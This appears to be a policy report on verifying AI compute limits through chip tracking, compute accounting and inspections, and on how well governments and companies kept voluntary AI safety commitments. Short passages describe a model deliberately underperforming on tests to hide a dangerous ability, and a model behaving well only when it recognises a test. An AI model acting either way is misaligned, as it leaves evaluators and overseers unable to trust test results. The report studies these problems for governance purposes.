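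To find undeclared sites, governments can search satellite images for unusual cooling equipment. Koopmanschap and Barten describe a test in which a computer program recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts but missed all four below that size. Smaller sites are also harder to single out because there are more of them. The world has an estimated 10,000 to 30,000 data centres above 0.1 megawatts, but only 335 to 1,325 above 10 megawatts. Small sites are hard to find in electricity records too, because millions of ordinary businesses use as much power as 100 chips. All these figures assume that nobody is trying to hide a site. Koopmanschap and Barten could not rule out that a state might conceal one with 10,000 to 100,000 chips.

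Chips can also help to prove where they are. A server at a known location sends a chip a random message, the chip signs it with a secret key, and the server times the reply. Light travels about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so if the round trip takes ten milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away. A slow reply proves little, because the network may be busy or someone may have delayed the signal. The method also fails if someone extracts the key and answers from elsewhere, and it cannot locate chips in a warehouse or disconnected from the network.

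Avellar and Grunewald report that engineers have built a basic location check for H100 chips and that Nvidia is developing its own for the newer Blackwell chips. In March 2026 the foreign affairs committee of the US House of Representatives unanimously approved a bill to require location checks on exported AI chips.

### Finding out what the chips are doing

Suppose inspectors know of a data centre with 100,000 chips. In a 30-day month it has 72 million chip-hours, slightly more than a run of 10²⁶ FLOP requires. The inspectors could use *compute accounting*, in which the owner logs the work and the inspectors confirm enough of it to show that the remaining hours are too few for a violation.

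If 90% of the hours are confirmed, 7.2 million a month remain unconfirmed, and a hidden run would take nearly ten months. If 99% are confirmed, it would take eight years. A lower limit requires more exact accounts. With a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, even the unconfirmed 1% would be enough for a prohibited run every month.

The computation that developers declare will never exactly match what their chips performed, however. Scher and Thiergart give the example of a developer that declares a run of 10²⁵ FLOP although its chips performed 1.5 × 10²⁵, because they repeated some calculations to save memory. Inspectors would have to know how much repetition is normal before treating the difference as evidence of cheating.

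#### Repeating some of the work

Inspectors can check an entry in the log by repeating part of the training it records. The developer saves the model at regular intervals during training, along with the data and settings for each step. Inspectors choose some intervals at random, run them again and see whether they arrive at approximately the same saved model. If a run has 1,000 intervals and the developer invented 100 of them, a check of 20 has an 88% chance of including at least one invented interval and needs only 2% as much computing as the original run.

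The calculation assumes that an invented interval always fails the test, but a developer might be able to construct a false record that passes. Baker and colleagues list the need for better tests for such records among the main unsolved problems.

#### Power and data traffic

Power use and other outside measurements provide a rougher check. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reports that programs trained on such measurements have recognised AI training with 95% accuracy, but that nobody has systematically tested them against operators who disguise their work. Scher and Thiergart thought a state could defeat many such checks if it accepted perhaps 20% slower training.

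Under one proposal, inspectors would first have access to an approved job's code while they recorded its pattern of power use. They would look at the code again only if the pattern changed. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) studies a similar problem in the laboratory, using measurements of the current supplied to an Nvidia H200 chip. Some of the measurements cover periods when training was hidden within the declared work of answering users' requests.

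Inspectors could also make large training runs impractical by keeping the connections between groups of chips slow. Chips that train a model together usually exchange huge amounts of data, but a group of 128 can answer users' questions while sending out little more than text. Scher and Thiergart consider slowing these connections one of the most promising methods, because inspectors can check the network equipment without seeing any code. But it would also restrict legitimate services that produce images or video, and better techniques for training over slow connections would make it less effective. According to Scher and colleagues, the MIRI draft would allow further limits on the chips' speed and numerical precision.

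*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording a data centre's traffic with the outside world. A device on the connection would reduce the traffic to *hashes*, short codes that change if the data changes but do not reveal what it contains. If inspectors later asked, the owner would have to show that the declared work matched the recorded hashes. Inspectors would still need to check separately whether that work was allowed.

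Devices between individual chips would give inspectors more detail, but Baker and colleagues note that the most thorough version would require manufacturers to redesign the equipment that connects the chips. Inspectors would also need the traffic unencrypted, or the key to decrypt it, which could make the data centre less secure.

#### Security features in the chips

The chips could also keep signed records of their own work. This would give inspectors the most direct view of that work, but Baker and colleagues doubt that present chips are secure enough. In 2024, researchers found 55 weaknesses in the relevant Intel and AMD security technologies. Replacing 4 million H100 chips with more secure ones would cost about $120 billion, at $30,000 each. Epoch AI counts five times that many frontier AI chips.

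Rival states would also have to trust each other's manufacturers. American inspectors might suspect that a chip designed by Huawei would report whatever the Chinese government wanted, while China might fear that an Nvidia chip contained a hidden way to spy on its users.

One way to reduce this problem is to put a separate, simpler processor beside the AI chip, inside a sealed box that disables the chip if anyone opens it. Engineers could add such boxes to existing chips, and both sides could examine the design. The processor could record what the chip does or control which other chips it communicates with.

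Some chip designs would enforce an agreement as well as monitor it. For example, a chip might slow to 1% of its normal speed unless a regulator renewed its licence. Inspectors would then worry less about hidden data centres, because unlicensed chips would be nearly useless. But a government that bought such chips would give whoever issued the licences power over its economy. Several governments could share that power by approving large training runs jointly, though according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* nobody has built a prototype of such a system.

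### Staff, witnesses and intelligence

People who work on a secret project can reveal what instruments miss. By Baker and colleagues' count, OpenAI publicly listed 287 contributors to its GPT-4 model, and Google listed 1,254 for Gemini. If each of 287 people independently had a 1% chance of reporting a violation, the chance that at least one would do so would be 94%, compared with 18% for a team of 20. A government would therefore keep a secret project small, choose loyal staff and watch them closely. AI could also reduce the number of people needed by taking over programming and research.

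Baker and colleagues suggest regular meetings between employees and inspectors, which would make it harder for governments to stop employees from talking. They also suggest perhaps paying those who reveal violations. Scher and Thiergart add guarantees of asylum. Inspectors could also ask many employees the same narrow set of questions and look for contradictions. These methods are cheap and need no new technology, but they depend on how frightened or loyal the staff are, which outsiders can hardly measure.

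Intelligence agencies can look for violations without the monitored state's permission, and they have often alerted the IAEA to nuclear violations. Few countries could do this well against the United States or China. The rest would have to rely on the two rivals to watch each other, and on whatever intelligence each chose to share.

### Checking work without exposing secrets

Inspectors who re-run a company's work need its code and its model weights, the learned numbers that make up the model. Anyone who stole the weights could run the model without paying to train it. Baker and colleagues propose doing these checks in a *trusted cluster*, a small computing centre that both sides help to secure. The inspectors would supply and guard the computers so the company could not interfere with the test. The company would control the surrounding room, block radio signals and make sure nobody left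 with its data.

The company's files would go into a room, and only a short result would come out, such as whether the work complied. A yes-or-no result contains one bit of information, while the weights of a large model can fill hundreds of gigabytes. Repeated tests would reveal more, so the two sides would have to agree on how many results could leave the room. They would also have to trust the security both inside and outside the room.

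*Confidential computing* aims to provide similar protection inside a chip. Both sides approve a test program in advance, the chip runs it on encrypted files, and a digital signature shows that the result came from that program. The UK AI Security Institute used it to pilot confidential safety tests with the AI company Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined. But *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reported in April 2026 that the version on AI chips did not yet work across several chips, while frontier training uses thousands. Nvidia also did not design its version to resist advanced physical attacks, which a government could attempt on chips in its own buildings.

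Inspectors can use similar tools to check that a company has released the model it tested. The chip computes a hash of the weights during the safety test and another when the model is in public use. If the hashes match, the weights are the same. Developers often adjust a model between outside testing and release, so the hashes may differ for innocent reasons, and inspectors would then need a secure record of the changes. Matching hashes also do not show that the test revealed what the model can do. A developer might deliberately make its model perform badly to hide a dangerous ability, or the model might do this itself, and Scher and Thiergart think it may be impossible to rule this out for very advanced AI.

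Monitoring equipment could be used for spying. Baker and colleagues suggest that all parties use the same simple, published designs, keep the devices off the internet and take apart a random sample. They admit this would be difficult, since each side would have to check both the design and the factories that made the devices.

Military work is harder to protect, because a government may want to hide what a data centre is for as well as what it computes. Scher and Thiergart recommend keeping AI data centres away from sensitive military sites. But if inspectors may never enter a military building, a government that wanted to carry out a prohibited run would have an obvious place to do it. An agreement could allow each side some closed buildings and have inspectors count the chips that went into them. Leaving a building with 1,000 chips closed would be fairly safe under a limit of 10²⁶ FLOP,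 which it would need eight years to reach, but not under a limit of 10²⁴, which it could reach within a month.

### How the methods combine and how ready they are

Baker and colleagues group the main methods into six layers: security features in chips, devices that monitor network traffic, power and other sensors combined with re-running computations, whistleblower programmes, interviews, and national intelligence. In principle, each layer could test all four of a state's claims if fully developed. If three layers each had a 50% chance of catching a violation and failed independently, together they would catch it 87.5% of the time. The chance would be lower if the same trick could defeat all three. Baker and colleagues treat satellites, cameras and searches for hidden sites only as supplements, because a determined state could probably evade them.

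Under Scher and Thiergart's approach, inspectors would first locate the chips, then exclude those that could not support a large run, and finally check the rest with whatever combination of methods was available. They also point out that if states let inspectors read the code running on their chips, inspections could start before engineers had perfected secure chips or trusted clusters. But this would require rival states to show each other some of their most valuable secrets.

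The table compares Scher and Thiergart's estimates from November 2024 with the ratings in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, which rated 20 hardware-related mechanisms in April 2026. "Near-term" means that a method needs engineering but no fundamental research.

| Method | Scher and Thiergart | *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* |
|---|---|---|
| Inspecting sites and counting chips | Under 1 year | Deployable now |
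| Chip register | Under 1 year | Near-term |
| Location by signal delay | 2–4 years | Near-term in software; strong protection against tampering needs research |
| Slow connections between groups of chips | Under 1 year | Near-term outside chips; speculative inside them |
| Re-running declared work | 1–5 years | Needs research |
| Secure processor beside each chip | 2–5 years | Needs research |
| Secure proof that the tested and released models match | 1–4 years | Needs research |
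| Whistleblowers and interviews | Under 1 year | Not rated |

Scher and Thiergart had low confidence in most of their estimates. They also assumed that governments would act as urgently as the United States did after the attacks of 11 September 2001, so the work could take much longer in ordinary politics.

The estimates for signal delay differ most clearly. Scher and Thiergart expected it to take two to four years, while Avellar and Grunewald think it possible in about one. Engineers have made progress since 2024, but the two estimates also concern different opponents. Avellar and Grunewald want to make smuggling harder and more expensive, and a check can do that even if some smugglers evade it. Scher and Thiergart consider a major power that has the chips in its own laboratories and will spend billions of dollars to cheat. The United States could therefore have a useful check on chip dealers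 within a year and still lack one that would satisfy it that the Chinese government was complying.

The studies also differ on whether to require slow connections between chips. Scher and Thiergart thought inspectors could impose them almost immediately with existing equipment, while *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites researchers who doubt their long-term value because developers are getting better at training over ordinary networks. Both could be right, since a method that is ready now might work for only a few years.

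Koopmanschap and Barten think satellites can find most data centres with 10,000 chips if nobody conceals them, but that detecting hidden sites is likely to be the first part of a verification system to fail as the computing limit falls. Scher and Thiergart suggest that searching for buildings might be effective only above about 50,000 chips, and prefer to track chips from the factory. A greater concern in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* is that the tools treaties most need, such as computing meters in chips and proofs of how a developer trained a model, are among the least developed. A good meter would help inspectors at declared data centres but would not help them find a building full of older chips without meters.

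Engineers have tried out several parts of such a system separately, including the location check on H100 chips and the confidential safety tests. The harder parts, such as chip meters that could resist a hostile government, exist mainly as designs. Funding has been small for a task of this size. Baker and colleagues found $4.1 million in grants in 2024 for research on secure processors for AI chips, and between $2 million and $10 million expected from a 2025 programme on chip-based safeguards.

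## Whether existing commitments have been kept

Researchers have checked how well governments and companies keep their voluntary promises on AI. Most of these checks show whether a government adopted a policy or a company published a document, but few show whether the policy or document changed how anyone builds or uses AI.

### What governments have done

UNESCO launched its Readiness Assessment Methodology in December 2022, after member states asked for help judging how prepared they were to carry out the Recommendation on AI ethics. It assesses whether a country's laws and policies are adequate and whether its officials and institutions have the technical skills they need, according to ITEdgeNews. About 50 countries have used the methodology or are using it, according to indicelatam.cl. That is roughly a quarter of the countries that endorsed the Recommendation. Chile was the first to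 complete the assessment, in under a year.

The results of countries' AI readiness assessments differ widely. The OECD's *Cambodia AI Readiness Assessment (RAM) Report 2025* (2026) says that Cambodia was working on personal data and cybersecurity laws but had no finalised national AI strategy. Assessors praised El Salvador's data protection and cybersecurity laws, according to Digital Watch's *UNESCO assessment supports ethical AI roadmap in El Salvador*. India's assessment drew on consultations with more than 600 participants, according to Digital Watch's *AI Readiness Assessment Report highlights India’s progress and gaps in ethical AI*.

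Governments help to produce these assessments. India's AI programme was UNESCO's partner, and El Salvador's AI agency cooperated on the report there. This gives assessors access to officials, but they are not independent auditors. Assessors also give credit for a law whether or not anyone obeys it. To find out whether a right to an explanation works, for example, they could take 200 refused benefit claims and count how many applicants received an explanation. The UN Development Programme's *Reading AI Readiness Backwards* (2026) comes closer to examining practice, using 26 country assessments to study what readiness means once people are already using AI.

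The G7 Research Group at the University of Toronto scores how well G7 members keep the promises their leaders make at summits, giving each member 100% for full compliance, 50% for partial compliance and 0% for none. *2025 G7 Kananaskis Summit Final Compliance Report* (van Nieuwstadt and Goheen, 2026) scores 20 of the 148 promises from the 2025 summit and finds average compliance of 80%. Compliance was higher for the promises on AI, and for one from the year before.

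| Promise | Summit | Average | Members that complied only partly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make AI foster inclusion and equal opportunities at work | 2024 | 94% | France |
| Keep investing in programmes that help small firms adopt AI | 2025 | 88% | Japan, United States |
| Adopt AI to build secure and affordable energy systems | 2025 | 88% | Japan, United Kingdom |

The high scores depend on what counts as compliance. For the 2024 promise, *2024 G7 Apulia Summit Final Compliance Report* (Rudolph and MacKellar, 2025) required four "strong actions" for full marks. Funding research, starting a retraining programme and leading a summit on AI and work all qualified as strong actions. The scoring did not measure whether women or rural workers found better jobs, so a government could score 100% while opportunities became less equal.

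The promises were also easy to keep, since most governments already wanted their firms to use more AI. None of the three required a government to restrict anything. The lowest score for 2025, 31%, went to a promise to develop a roadmap for trade in critical minerals. A roadmap is a specific product, so analysts could not count loosely related activity as success. The scores are therefore weak evidence of whether the same governments would obey a limit on AI.

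### What companies promised the White House

In 2023 President Biden's administration obtained eight voluntary commitments from 15 AI companies, and Apple joined in July 2024. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) divided the commitments into 30 indicators, such as whether a company has a programme to detect threats from its own staff. A company earned a point for each indicator that its public documents showed it had met by the end of 2024.

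The 16 companies scored an average of 53% for keeping their commitments. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%, although Apple had had only five months to act on its commitments. The weakest area was protecting model weights from theft, where the average was 17% and eleven companies scored zero. The next weakest, at 34%, was encouraging outsiders to report flaws, for instance by paying bounties. Companies averaged 92% on labelling AI-generated sound and images, but most of the eight that made no such content earned the points automatically. The eight that did make it averaged 84%.

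The security scores may be too low, because a company may guard its weights well but not publish how, since a description could help thieves. Other scores may be too high. Meta earned the point for protecting children by working with child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents anyone from detecting child abuse material. All 16 companies earned the point for reporting what their models can do, which they have a commercial reason to advertise anyway. Wang and colleagues had no scores from before 2023, so they could not tell how much the promises had changed what companies do.

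### The Seoul commitments

At the Seoul summit in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and four more joined later, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. Each company promised to publish a framework for managing severe risks, with thresholds above which it would consider a risk intolerable. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) quotes the most demanding promise, "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if safeguards could not keep risks below those thresholds.

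Publishing a framework is the easiest part to check. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve companies that had published one by late 2025 and six that had not, including the French company Mistral and the Chinese company Zhipu. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on devices. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) found that Mistral and Zhipu, now called Z.ai, still had no framework in June 2026.

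The published frameworks commit companies to less than their length suggests. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored all twelve on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% (Cohere) to 34% (Anthropic), with a median of 18%. The criteria required much more than the Seoul text did, so these scores do not mean that companies broke most of their promises. But a company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, so unrealistic standards do not fully explain the low scores.

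The frameworks' wording makes breaches hard to identify. Many companies wrote that they "may consider" important steps such as a pause, and several measured risk relative to what competitors had already released. If every company measured risk this way, each could lower its standards a little because the others had.

The Future of Life Institute reports that by mid-2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause. The institute also gives companies letter grades, which partly reflect its own policy views because one indicator rewards companies whose leaders endorse a ban on superintelligence. Its finding about the pledges does not depend on the grades, and one of the four companies has explained its change at length.

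Anthropic's earlier policy included a commitment to pause (Williams and Freund, *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*). In February, Anthropic (2026) announced a new policy that separates what the company will do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic explained that its tests could not clearly show whether a model had crossed a threshold, that the political climate had turned against regulation, and that no company could provide the strictest safeguards alone.

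It is hard to say whether this broke the Seoul commitment, because companies set their own thresholds and can rewrite them before a model reaches them. A company that does so openly may technically keep its commitment, but the commitment then gives other companies and governments little assurance.

### The Hiroshima reports

The code of conduct from the G7's Hiroshima AI Process lists eleven actions for AI developers. The OECD has run a reporting framework for the code since February 2025, and 25 organisations reported in the first round. The questions covered topics such as risk assessment and incident reporting, according to the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*. Hersey (2025) notes in *A hint of an AI ‘Brussels effect’?* that the answers varied widely, partly because the form had so little structure.

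OECD (2026) describes a second version, launched on 28 May 2026, which has a simpler form, covers AI agents and asks separate questions of companies that develop models, build applications or only use AI. More than 50 organisations pledged to complete a report, and the OECD encouraged them to do so by 1 September. Three months later, at the end of November, only about 20 of them appeared on the OECD's public list. Amazon, Mistral and SoftBank were among those with no 2026 report there. The pledge set no binding deadline, so the others may still report.

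Others, including Anthropic, reported without having pledged. The list contained 35 reports for 2026 in all, including those from OpenAI, Microsoft, the Paris transport operator RATP and a Korean preparatory school, but none from Meta, xAI or the Chinese developers. A government using the list to learn how the leading laboratories manage risk would therefore find some of them missing and many reports from organisations that build no frontier models.

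During the pilot of the second version, OECD staff checked that an organisation was eligible, had answered every question and had supplied working links, according to the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*. They did not check whether the answers were true. The pilot rules allowed the OECD to delist an organisation whose conduct did not match its report, but someone else would first have to discover the mismatch.

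### Why conduct is harder to check than hardware

Two of the researchers who scored the White House commitments agreed on only 76% of their initial judgements, largely because the wording was vague, whereas two inspectors counting the chips in a room should reach the same number. One commitment was to "empower" the teams responsible for users' safety, which the researchers took to mean that a company named such a team and gave it adequate resources or authority. Another group could reasonably have counted how often the team stopped a product's release, and reached a different score.

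Tests of a model's behaviour are more direct, but they cover only a small part of it. If a tester tries 3,000 requests typical of real use and sees no dangerous answer, they can be 95% confident that the model fails less than about once in 1,000 requests. A service that handles ten million requests a day could still give nearly 10,000 dangerous answers daily. The tester would know even less about kinds of request that nobody thought to try. Stelling and colleagues found that most companies had hardly any process for finding unknown risks.

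Some tests are also hard to interpret. Anthropic's models now pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company can no longer argue strongly that the models pose little risk. But passing does not show that a model would help someone make a weapon. Trials with people working in a laboratory would provide better evidence, but they take so long that more powerful models are available before the trials finish.

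A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test. Volkswagen's diesel cars did this until 2015, because engineers had programmed them to cut their emissions under laboratory conditions. An AI model might learn to do it without anyone intending that. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of ordinary cases but recognises 90% of tests and behaves well in those. In 3,000 tests it would misbehave about 3 times instead of 30. Researchers exposed Volkswagen by measuring emissions on the road, and AI testers could compare test results with records of real use. They would need the company's records, and either users' permission or some protection for users' privacy.

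Much of the remaining evidence comes from the companies under review. The Future of Life Institute accepted official reports as truthful because it could not verify them. Anthropic and Meta said in its survey that they had put most of their frameworks into practice, but a company can answer such a survey without showing its records to an outsider.

### What outside testers can see

Government institutes can test whether a model helps with cyberattacks or weapons, and whether its safeguards are easy to defeat. By the end of 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic had signed agreements that gave the American institute direct access to their models, and its successor has similar agreements with five companies. The agreements are voluntary, so access depends partly on the companies' continued cooperation.

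Private evaluators also test models before release, but in mid-2026 the Future of Life Institute's reviewers found almost no independent review of companies' own safety tests. OpenAI and Google DeepMind paid some of their evaluators, and other companies disclosed little about whether evaluators could publish freely. OpenAI acknowledged that outsiders had finished testing a model only after its staff had been using it widely for some time. Tests that finish this late cannot prevent harm that a model might cause during earlier use inside the company.

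Access to a model is also not enough to check most promises. Evaluators can learn what the model does, but they would need internal records and staff interviews to find out whether managers followed the company's framework. Anthropic's new policy partly addresses this by providing for outside experts to read the company's risk reports, with few or no redactions, and publish their assessment. However, in February 2026 none of Anthropic's models was yet powerful enough to require such a review.

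New state laws add some pressure. California requires large developers to publish a framework and can fine them up to $1 million for each violation of it, although Stelling and colleagues note that what counts as a violation is unclear. Developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that it had no written policy requiring it to notify any outside body, so state law requires more reporting than the company had promised.

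### Habits or substitutes

Supporters of voluntary commitments argue that they build habits and shared measures that lawmakers can later use. Anthropic credits its policy with pushing it to develop better filters against requests for help with chemical and biological weapons. It also notes that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar policies within months, and that California, New York and the EU then wrote such frameworks into their rules. Anthropic has an interest in this account, but the sequence of events supports it. A Brookings Institution review by Munkhbayar, Nadgir and colleagues (2026) found that preparing the Hiroshima reports was useful inside companies as well as to outsiders.

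Critics think companies' voluntary commitments give governments an excuse not to legislate. The White House commitments were meant to last until regulation covered the same issues, but Congress has not passed a general law on AI. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) describes the voluntary system as eroding before governments have a durable alternative. The Future of Life Institute urged OpenAI and Google DeepMind to align their positions on legislation with their safety commitments, which suggests that a company can promise caution while resisting regulation.

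Both accounts may be right about different promises. Companies have kept up easy practices, such as publishing test results, and some of these have become law. They have retreated from the promise to pause, and pausing could lose them their position in the market. The new laws also let companies write much of their own frameworks, so legislators may have copied the vagueness of the voluntary commitments along with their useful parts.

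Researchers could test the two accounts by scoring companies before and after a promise and comparing signatories with similar companies that did not sign. If signatories rose from 40% to 60% while the others rose from 30% to 45%, the promise would explain at most about 5 of the 20 points, assuming both groups would otherwise have improved equally. Records of legislative debates would support the critics if lawmakers repeatedly cited voluntary commitments as a reason to reject or delay a bill. Bills that turned those commitments into enforceable duties would support the defenders. The promise to pause needs a different test, because it matters only when a company has a valuable model that it cannot make safe. Outsiders would have to know about models the company decided not to release to learn whether it kept its word.
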